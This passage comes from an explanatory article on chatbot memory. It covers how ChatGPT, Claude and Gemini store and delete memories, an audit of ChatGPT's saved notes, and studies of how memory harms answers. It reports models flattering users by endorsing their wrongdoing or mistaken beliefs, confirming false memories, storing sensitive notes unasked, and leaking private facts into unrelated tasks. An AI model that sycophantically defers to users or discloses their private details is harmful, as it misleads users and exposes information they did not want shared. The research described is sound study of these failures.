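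The tests also seldom measure whether a fact shapes a reply to a question that doesn't mention it. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) adds questions, similar to Maya's request for noodles, that test whether replies respect constraints that follow from earlier conversations. As the conversations got longer, recall of single facts stayed steady, recall of events spread over time declined gradually, and performance on the constraint questions fell sharply.

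Model judges make errors too. LongMemEval's judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time, but even a 2% disagreement rate would affect ten questions, and a system scoring 95.6% got only 22 wrong. The judge's instructions are also lenient on dates, so it accepts 19 days when the answer is 18. Memora takes a majority vote of three model judges, which matched human ratings 88.3% of the time. In MemOps, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored slightly higher in the hard setting than in the easy one, which Hao and colleagues attribute partly to an unstable judge. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) runs its judge three times and reports the variation, a simple precaution that helps show when a small lead is noise.

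Companies that sell memory products publish many of the highest scores, and their figures often aren't comparable. They may use different language models to write the answers, and sometimes they measure different things. Zhu and Wu, whose company sells a rival system, point out that Supermemory's headline figure is the rate at which the right memory appears among the top 15 search results, not the share of correct answers. The MemOps result on retrieval is more convincing because it goes against the researchers' commercial interest. Most of Hao's team work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS, and they report that a plain keyword search over whole sessions beat MemOS by six points.

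## What do the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep?

People who want a chatbot to remember them usually rely on the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These features have to go through the same steps as the research systems, from choosing what to save to deleting it, but much less has been published about how they handle each step. The companies have rebuilt the features several times since 2024. Researchers have checked what one of the three, ChatGPT, stored about real users.

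### ChatGPT's three versions

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) explained that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. ChatGPT kept these notes, called saved memories, in a list that users could read and delete from. From September 2024, it also notified users whenever it changed the list.

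OpenAI's *Dreaming* later described this version as limited. ChatGPT wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It forgot whatever it hadn't written down, and the notes tended to go out of date.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and works out what might be useful later. A passing remark can now influence a new chat even if the user didn't ask ChatGPT to remember it. At first dreaming only supplemented the saved memories. Gangwar (2026) reported in June 2026, in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, that the current version can work without them. OpenAI says it also cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the new system.

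| Version | What starts a write | What users can read | What users can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories (2024) | A cue during the conversation | The list of notes | Delete a note, or tell ChatGPT to forget something |
| Saved memories and first dreaming (2025) | A cue, or the background process | The list, and what ChatGPT reports when asked | The same, and switch off the use of past chats |
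| Current dreaming (2026) | The background process | A summary by topic, with sources under some replies | Correct the summary, or restrict what ChatGPT brings up |

The current version also revises memories as time passes. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. In OpenAI's example of the older behaviour, a user back home in California asks for takeaway and gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore.

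Mem0 and Zep, by contrast, retire a fact when a newer one contradicts it. OpenAI's method can revise a memory without a new message, but only by assuming that the trip went ahead. If the user cancelled it without telling ChatGPT, the revised memory would be wrong.

The summary is easier to read than a long list, but less complete. OpenAI warns in its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that the summary can omit details and that the sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. So Maya can't tell from the summary alone whether ChatGPT has a record of her allergy.

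Some users preferred the list of saved memories to the summary. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum called *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one wrote that the notes had served as a "lightweight configuration layer" rather than as casual personalisation. Users can switch back where OpenAI offers the option.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI compared the three versions on its paid Plus and Pro plans, with a separate test for each thing it wants memory to do. It published the scores as charts, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives the figures.

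| Test | Example | What earns credit | Earlier scores | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | "What would I need to buy" for my underwater camera setup? | Using the right stored facts, such as the camera model | 41.5% (2024), 67.9% (2025) | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | A vegetarian asks for meal ideas | Suggestions that respect the preference | 31.4% (year not given) | 71.3% |
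| Staying current | Someone asks for takeaway after a trip has ended | An answer that takes account of the time that has passed | 52.2% (2025) | 75.1% |

The gains are large, but the current system still fails about one in six factual questions and one in four questions that depend on the passage of time. Maya's request for noodles is most like the preference test, where the system fails nearly three times in ten.

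OpenAI wrote these tests and ran them on its own product. Its announcement doesn't include the number of questions or whether all three versions used the same language model. If they didn't, some of the improvement may come from better models rather than better memory. The percentages also depend heavily on the questions. ChatGPT with saved memories answered 58% correctly in the LongMemEval researchers' small test, compared with 41.5% in OpenAI's.

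All three tests mainly measure whether ChatGPT uses what it has stored. A system could do well on them and still bring up personal details where they don't belong. OpenAI counts instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences, so the second test may include some cases where ChatGPT should leave something out. But none of the tests checks whether ChatGPT should have stored the information.

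### Claude

Claude's memory began as a way to search and retrieve past chats. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools, he found one that searched past conversations and another that retrieved recent ones. Anthropic then added a written summary of the user's chats, which the software updated every 24 hours and supplied to each new chat outside a project (a folder of related chats). According to Syracuse University, memory of this kind reached all users, including those on the free plan, in March 2026.

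Anthropic has since replaced the summary for almost everyone. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves individual topics during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next chat can take this into account immediately.

OpenAI has moved ChatGPT from separate notes written during the chat to a summary written in the background, while Anthropic has moved Claude from a summary to separate notes. A background process can compare many conversations before it writes anything. Separate notes are available sooner, and a user can open, edit or delete each one.

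Memory is on by default on Claude's free and paid personal plans. For business customers, it starts on for each member in most organisations created since 31 October 2026, while in older ones each member has to turn it on. Searching past chats is a separate feature, on by default but available only on paid plans. Each search appears as a step in the conversation, and a search within one project doesn't include chats from another.

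By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics, including health, religion and politics. An allergy is health information, so Claude would probably not save Maya's unless she changed the setting. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice offering to turn the setting on. If Maya dismissed the notice and had a paid plan, Claude could still find Monday's chat, but only if it searched for allergies when she asked about noodles. Claude never saves some other information, such as government ID numbers and criminal history, even if the user asks.

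### Gemini

Google started with notes that users wrote themselves. Users can type in something for Gemini to remember or ask it to remember something during a chat, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. In August 2025 Google added a setting that lets Gemini learn from past conversations, and PYMNTS reported in *Google’s Gemini App Can Now Remember or Forget Past Conversations* that it was on by default. Google says this setting retains key details and preferences that the user has shared.

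Gemini now also draws on other Google services if the user connects them, including Google Photos, YouTube and Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Google says that for each request, Gemini determines whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. If Gemini wrongly rules one out, the answer would leave out a relevant fact even if Google has it stored.

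*Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compared the makers' help pages in September 2026 and found that Gemini's memory works only for adults with a personal account who have turned on a broader privacy setting that lets Google save their activity. Google also uses saved activity to train its models, so users who want the memory have to accept that too.

### Deleting a memory

If Maya wants a chatbot to forget her allergy, deleting the chat in which she mentioned it isn't always enough, and the companies give different instructions.

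| Product | How to remove a fact | If the user deletes only the original chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Delete it from the summary or saved notes, and from every chat, file and connected app that contains it | A saved note made from the chat can remain |
| Claude | Delete the memory entry | The entry remains |
| Gemini | Start by deleting every chat that contains it | Gemini can still use other chats that mention it |

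ChatGPT users can select "Don't mention this again", but OpenAI says this only changes what ChatGPT brings up and does not delete the source of the information. If a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Claude now keeps memory entries until the user deletes them, even if the user deletes the conversation they came from. Under the old summary, Anthropic removed the contents of deleted conversations within 24 hours, so a user who learned that rule may think a fact has gone when it hasn't. Users can turn memory off by pausing it, which keeps existing entries, or by resetting it, which permanently deletes them.

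Avoiding a memory is easier than deleting it later. ChatGPT's temporary chats and Claude's incognito chats don't add to memory. Claude users can also switch memory off for a single chat before sending the first message, though a later search can still find that chat.

### Moving memories to another chatbot

A user can move memories from ChatGPT to Claude by copying a prompt from Claude and pasting it into ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the prompt asks ChatGPT to list every memory, with dates and in the user's own words where possible. The user then pastes the reply into Claude, which turns it into memory entries.

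When a user transfers memories from ChatGPT to Claude, either model can lose some of the facts. ChatGPT can report only what it retrieves. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests using ChatGPT's slower Thinking mode, which produces a more thorough summary. Anthropic warns that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work, although its main help page lists the people and places in a user's life among the things Claude remembers.

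Google offers the same method and also lets users upload their entire chat history from ChatGPT or Claude as a file of up to 5 gigabytes (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). The upload preserves the original messages, but Google saves the imported chats with the user's activity and may train its models on them. The tool isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

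*A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) argues that the memory a user takes to another AI company records what a system inferred the user meant, more than what the user said. Part of this claim can be checked, and researchers have compared stored notes with the messages behind them.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people, most of whom lived in Europe or the United States. The donors had obtained their histories under the GDPR, the European data-protection law that lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. The histories recorded each time ChatGPT saved a memory, and the researchers traced each memory back to the user's message. They found 2,050 saved memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

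The users had asked for only 84 of the notes, about 4%, and ChatGPT had written the rest unprompted. This fits OpenAI's 2024 statement that ChatGPT could pick up details itself, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember.

The true share of requested notes may be somewhat higher, because Dash and colleagues identified requests by wording such as "remember", "note that" or "save". The examples they list are all in English, and 30 of the 65 users chatted mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed as many requests as it found, ChatGPT would have written more than nine in ten of the notes without being asked.

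The researchers had GPT-4o classify each note using the legal definitions of personal data. It classed 28% of the notes as personal data and 7% as belonging to the special categories that the law protects more strictly, such as health and religion. Only about 4% of the notes contained health information, but 35% of participants had at least one such note. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 notes.

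When Dash and colleagues checked OpenAI's policy in January 2026, the company stated that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. They didn't report how many of the sensitive notes users had requested, but 7% of the 2,050 notes, or about 144, were labelled sensitive. Even if all 84 user requests had concerned sensitive information, ChatGPT would have written about 60 such notes without being asked. Errors in GPT-4o's labels could change that number, though probably not to zero. On its current help page, OpenAI no longer makes this promise and warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

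Just over half of the notes (52%) described the user's state of mind, for example a fear of failure when making career decisions. Most were less intrusive than this example. Preferences or wishes appeared in 73% of them, and remembering preferences is much of what the feature is for.

The notes were mostly accurate. Dash and colleagues describe 84% of them as directly grounded in what users wrote, but they define the measure behind this figure as the share of a note's words that also appear in the user's history, and a long history contains most common words anyway. The overlap was 47% when each note was compared with only the message that triggered it.

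Their other test is more informative. GPT-4o rated how well the user's history supported each note:

| Rating | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Stated directly, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Some notes got the lowest rating only because GPT-4o couldn't see a file the user had uploaded. Others got it because ChatGPT inferred slightly more than the user had said. For example, when one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The history that GPT-4o checked also included earlier notes, so one mistaken note could make a later one look well supported.

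For Claude and Gemini, the main evidence is still the companies' own descriptions. The audit covers only ChatGPT's saved memories and predates the June 2026 version, but Dash and colleagues also estimated what might happen if ChatGPT drew a memory from every message, which is somewhat closer to what dreaming does. Only about one message in eleven had led to a memory in their data. They trained or prompted open models to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories and ran them on about 13,600 of the 22,971 messages. The share of memories with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. However, the researchers had already removed messages without sensitive data unless ChatGPT had made a memory from them, which could account for the rise.

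They also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that suggests less revealing wording before the user sends a message. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a general question about how to quit. In a small test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the new versions less revealing, and the replies remained similar. But less revealing messages can make later chats less helpful. If Maya asked only for noodle dishes without peanuts, ChatGPT would be less likely to store anything about her health, but more likely to suggest peanut sauce on Thursday.

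## When does remembering the user make answers worse?

Two people who ask a chatbot with memory the same question may get different replies, because the context window holds different notes about each of them. One person's replies can also change as their notes do. Some of this variation is intended, since a vegetarian and a meat-eater should get different recipes. But a factual question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, has one right answer, which shouldn't depend on what the chatbot has stored about the person asking.

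A tester can find out how a memory affects answers by asking the same question with and without the stored notes, keeping the model and its other instructions the same. If q is the question and M the notes, the test compares P(reply | q, M) with P(reply | q). One reply of each kind isn't enough, because answers also vary by chance. Suppose Maya's chatbot answers 70% of the time that cooked rice keeps for four days. Ten fresh chats could easily produce that answer anywhere from five to nine times, so getting it seven times without her notes and five times with them wouldn't show that the notes had any effect.

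A real difference shows that the notes had an effect, but someone still has to judge whether it was justified. One workable rule is that a note should change a reply only if it changes what the right reply is. Maya's allergy changes which dinners are safe. Her mentioning that her grandmother keeps cooked rice for a week doesn't affect how quickly rice spoils. The rule is harder to apply to advice. If Maya asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister, her notes may contain both what her sister did beforehand, which is relevant, and Maya's wish to be in the right, which isn't.

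### Agreeing with the user

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) compared models' replies with and without the real conversations of 38 students at US colleges. The students had used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers gave five models ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had decided that the poster was at fault in all ten. GPT-4o judged a reply sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong.

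Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student based on that conversation.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with whole conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
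| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The researchers had rewritten the conflicts so that any student could plausibly have had them, so little in a profile could justify a kinder verdict. For the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it summarised. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the facts in it. Random conversations with nothing about the student also made Gemini more sycophantic by 9 points and Llama by 15. A careful test therefore also needs a third condition, with unrelated text of the same length, to separate the effect of the user's details from the effect of longer input.

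The students also rated how well explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Having the conversation made no significant difference by itself. The explanations matched a student's views more closely only when the model could infer those views, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Memory can also change answers to questions that have a right answer. For *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief. They stored each conversation in a commercial memory system and asked a related question. Among questions a model answered correctly without any context, they counted how often it switched to the answer the belief implied. On science and medicine, GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time when it had the whole conversation and 2.6 to 3.7% of the time when it had notes from a memory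 system. On moral dilemmas, it switched 5.7% of the time with the conversation, 18.1% with notes from Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0.

When a chatbot switched its answer to a moral dilemma, it usually endorsed something most people consider wrong, because the dilemmas came from a collection that had left out controversial norms. The "right" answers were a crowd's verdicts, though, and one could argue that a chatbot should respect a user's own principles.

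Memory reduces factual accuracy more in weaker models. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on factual questions where the user's past remarks pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 74% of questions correctly without memory and 56 to 63% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 49% to 26 to 36%.

Notes can harm answers more than the conversation they came from because they often keep the user's belief and omit the chatbot's correction. Bensal and colleagues compared conversations in which the chatbot supported the user's mistaken belief with ones in which it objected. On the moral dilemmas, the objection cut the switching rate from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% when the user also accepted the correction.

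Stored beliefs can also improve answers. When the stored belief was correct, models that had been wrong without it switched to the right answer 72 to 87% of the time on moral questions and 38 to 43% on science questions. The models seem to give stored beliefs a lot of weight whether or not those beliefs are correct.

### Notes used where they don't belong

Even a true note about a user can worsen the answer to an unrelated question. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a list of notes about an invented user, ten on average, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the model had to ignore notes from another part of the user's life. In another 200, the notes contained a belief or self-image, but the question called for a neutral answer. In the last 100, a good answer required using a note. Each model answered each of the first 400 questions three times, and failed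 a question if any of the three replies was bad.

| Model | Used unrelated notes | Deferred to stored beliefs | Failed to use a needed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The researchers built the first two sets with a search that favoured combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. The three-reply rule also raises the rates. With one reply counted per question, GPT-5.2 deferred to stored beliefs 36% of the time instead of 59%.

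The experiment shows that the notes caused most of the failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced them with another user's notes on a sample of questions, the rate at which models deferred to the user's beliefs fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with 1,700 questions about 20 speakers from LoCoMo. Adding memory lowered scores by 26 to 61%, where a higher score means less overuse of memory. On questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 with no memory, 77.6 with plain retrieval and 48.2 with Mem0. The memory systems returned notes even when none was relevant, and the models gave each token of the notes more than twice as much attention as each token of the question.

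MemOS recalled more than plain retrieval did, but it also overused what it remembered more. It answered 78% of the ordinary LoCoMo questions correctly, compared with 49% for plain retrieval, but scored 41.9 against 56.0 on overuse, where higher is better. About half of the OP-Bench questions test for repetition, measured by how similar a model's replies to one user are. That part is the least convincing, because replies that all respect one person's tastes are bound to resemble each other.

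The kind of note also matters. In *Memory Makes the Difference*, Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort retrieved messages by the role they could play in a reply. They then compared GPT-4o's replies when it saw only messages containing the answer with its replies when it also saw another kind. The table counts only the questions whose score changed and gives the share that improved, so 50% means no net effect. Each cell lists the figure for LongMemEval first, then the figure for another set of long conversations.

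| Kind of message added | Correct answer | Respects what the user said earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying (identifies who or what the question is about) | 60%, 100% | 75%, 100% |
| Enriching (adds useful detail) | 53%, 65% | 50%, 71% |
| Distracting (looks relevant but misleads) | 42%, 50% | 39%, 33% |
| Irrelevant | 46%, 53% | 38%, 36% |

Results look best for clarifying messages, but these were scarce, so the figures rest on very few questions. Distracting and irrelevant messages did little harm to correctness, but they made GPT-4o more likely to overlook something the user had asked for, such as avoiding peanuts.

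Wang and colleagues also compared replies with all kinds of memory against replies with none. Memory greatly improved answers to questions about the user's past. But when it changed the accuracy of general facts in a reply, it made accuracy worse 71% of the time on one set and 82% on the other. They attribute this to the replies with memory making more specific claims, which gave the judge more to mark wrong.

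### Outdated and false notes

Some notes are true when the chatbot saves them but later go out of date. In an example from *STALE* (2026), a note that a user cycles to work every day would become wrong if the user started working from home.

A model can answer worse when its memory retrieves an outdated fact along with the current one. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B answered 53% of questions about changed preferences correctly when Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, and 26% when it retrieved the old one as well.

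Other notes were never true in the way the chatbot interprets them. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes pretending to invest in shares and clearly stating that it was for fun. Almost six months later, while Grush was planning real investments, the chatbot reported how much one of the imaginary holdings had gained. This is one journalist's experience, but the mistake is understandable because a short note about a purchase can easily omit that it was a game. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an assistant rewrites a user's claim as guidance for itself and then applies it to other subjects.

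Memory can also make a chatbot more likely to confirm things the user never said. Hu and colleagues asked about plausible but false versions of users' memories, as if Maya asked, "Remember when I told you I'm allergic to cashews?" GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting such suggestions was 68 out of 100 without memory and 22 to 27 with it. A model with no notes can reply that it has no record, but a note about Maya's peanut allergy is close enough to the false claim for the model to agree.

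### Private facts in the wrong setting

People also use chatbots to write to others, and a fact Maya is happy for her chatbot to know may not belong in an email to her employer. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a test of this called CIMemories, which gives a model an invented user with about 100 stored facts and a series of tasks. The test labels each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. For example, a loan application needs the user's income but not their medical history.

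The risk of inappropriate disclosure grows with use. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that after 48 tasks, a small Qwen model had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the facts at least once. If the risk for each fact were independent and the same in every task, a rate of 0.6% per task would produce roughly that total, because 1 − 0.994⁴⁸ ≈ 0.25. A chatbot that seems discreet in any one message could therefore still reveal a good deal over a year. The paper's training method kept the figure below 5%.

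Searching the finished text for private facts won't catch every leak. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests whether an outsider can work out from ordinary text which notes the model had in its context window. In one example, the text repeated a note about four days of leave from work. In another, the text never mentioned the note, but the paper's method could still detect better than chance that the model had seen it. It is safer to keep a note out of the context window when the task doesn't need it.

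### What reduces the harm

Most remedies researchers have tested filter the notes, change how the model sees them, or change what the software saves. The table gives average results. The first three rows use PersistBench's questions, and the last three use Bensal and colleagues' moral dilemmas. For the last three, Mem0 is the starting point and LoCoMo is the check on recall.

| Remedy | Unwanted effect | Useful memory |
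|---|---|---|
| Drop notes below a similarity of 0.6 to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Use of unrelated notes 50% → 0%; deferring to beliefs 88% → 14% | Failures 20% → 97% |
| Have a second model choose the notes (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Use of unrelated notes 50% → 31%; deferring to beliefs almost unchanged | Failures 19% → 27% |
| Group the notes by area of life (Hannoon and colleagues) | Use of unrelated notes down 8.8 points; deferring to beliefs about 96% → 95% | Failures 23% → 21% |
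| Warn the model that notes may be mere opinions (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy 41.0% → 26.5% | Recall 73.6% → 72.6% |
| Extract notes from the assistant's replies too (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy 41.0% → 20.3% | Recall 73.6% → 75.2% |
| Save a summary of both sides instead of notes (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy 41.0% → 12.8% | Recall 73.6% → 75.7% |

A strict similarity threshold amounts to switching memory off, whereas grouping notes by topic is less drastic. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, put the notes under headings such as health, family and schedule, and let a model add headings when none fitted. This helped all seven models they tested, but it did almost nothing about mistaken beliefs, because a mistaken belief about health belongs under the health heading and is relevant to a health question.

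Saving a summary of both sides looks like the best remedy in the table. It addresses the cause that Bensal and colleagues identified, and their summaries were about as short as ordinary notes, so the gain didn't come from extra text. But they compared it only with Mem0. Their summaries also couldn't reconcile new information with old, so the researchers expect the method to get worse as a user's history grows.

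Warnings in the prompt can improve answers on some tasks and worsen them on others. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek V4 Flash to use memory only where appropriate, its score rose by 31.6% on questions where memory conflicted with evidence and the model had the full dialogue, but its scores fell by 13 to 21% on questions that called for personalisation. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered scores by 10 to 28% on average, much as challenges that offer no new argument or evidence often make models abandon right answers.

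Expiry rules help with facts that go out of date, as the *Fortunate Recall* tests showed.

None of these experiments had the chatbot ask the user whether a note is still correct. Bensal and colleagues' finding about users who accept a correction suggests that asking could work well if the software saves the reply. Asking often would annoy people, so it makes most sense for notes that could cause real harm if outdated.

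A chat without memory, such as ChatGPT's temporary chats, removes the influence of the notes but not sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave five models no notes, the models' replies still failed the belief questions about 30% of the time. The judge had access to the notes, though, so it may have counted some accidental agreement with them as failures. A memory-free chat suits a question about how long rice keeps, but Maya would have to remember to mention her allergy before asking for a recipe.

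### How much should a chatbot keep?

One argument for a broad memory is that it is hard to know in advance what will matter. Software that saves little may miss the one fact that would have prevented a dangerous suggestion. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had only messages that lacked the answer, correctness fell on at least 90% of the questions where it changed.

Defenders can also argue that misuse is a fault of current models that training will fix, and the evidence gives them some support. Across the 18 models in PersistBench, skill at using needed notes was only weakly correlated with misuse of unrelated notes (−0.38) and of notes about the user's beliefs (−0.25). Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at using needed notes and among the better models at ignoring unrelated ones. GPT 5.1's sycophancy didn't change significantly with either kind of student context. Developers may therefore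 be able to reduce misuse without making models worse at using the notes they need.

The argument for storing few notes about a user is that each one can be misused in every later chat, while most questions don't depend on who is asking. Pulipaka and colleagues advise developers that the most effective protection is to keep inappropriate notes from being stored or reused indiscriminately. Tests may also understate the harm from large memories. PersistBench used about ten notes per user, but in the ChatGPT histories that Dash and colleagues examined, users with any saved memories had 32 on average. Users can't easily notice the harm, because they would have to repeat their questions in a chat without memory.

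The experiments support limiting the kinds of notes a chatbot saves more than limiting the number. A chatbot that forgets an allergy, a deadline or a preferred language will make mistakes, because these facts limit what a good reply can be. A user's opinion about a factual question improves few answers and can bias many, so there is a good argument for not saving it, or for saving the correction with it. Hypotheticals and games belong in a chat without memory.

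Sorting notes by kind isn't enough to decide how to handle health information. Maya's allergy is one of the most useful things a chatbot could know about her, but she may not want it in an email to her employer. The software has to control both whether to keep a note like this and which tasks can use it.
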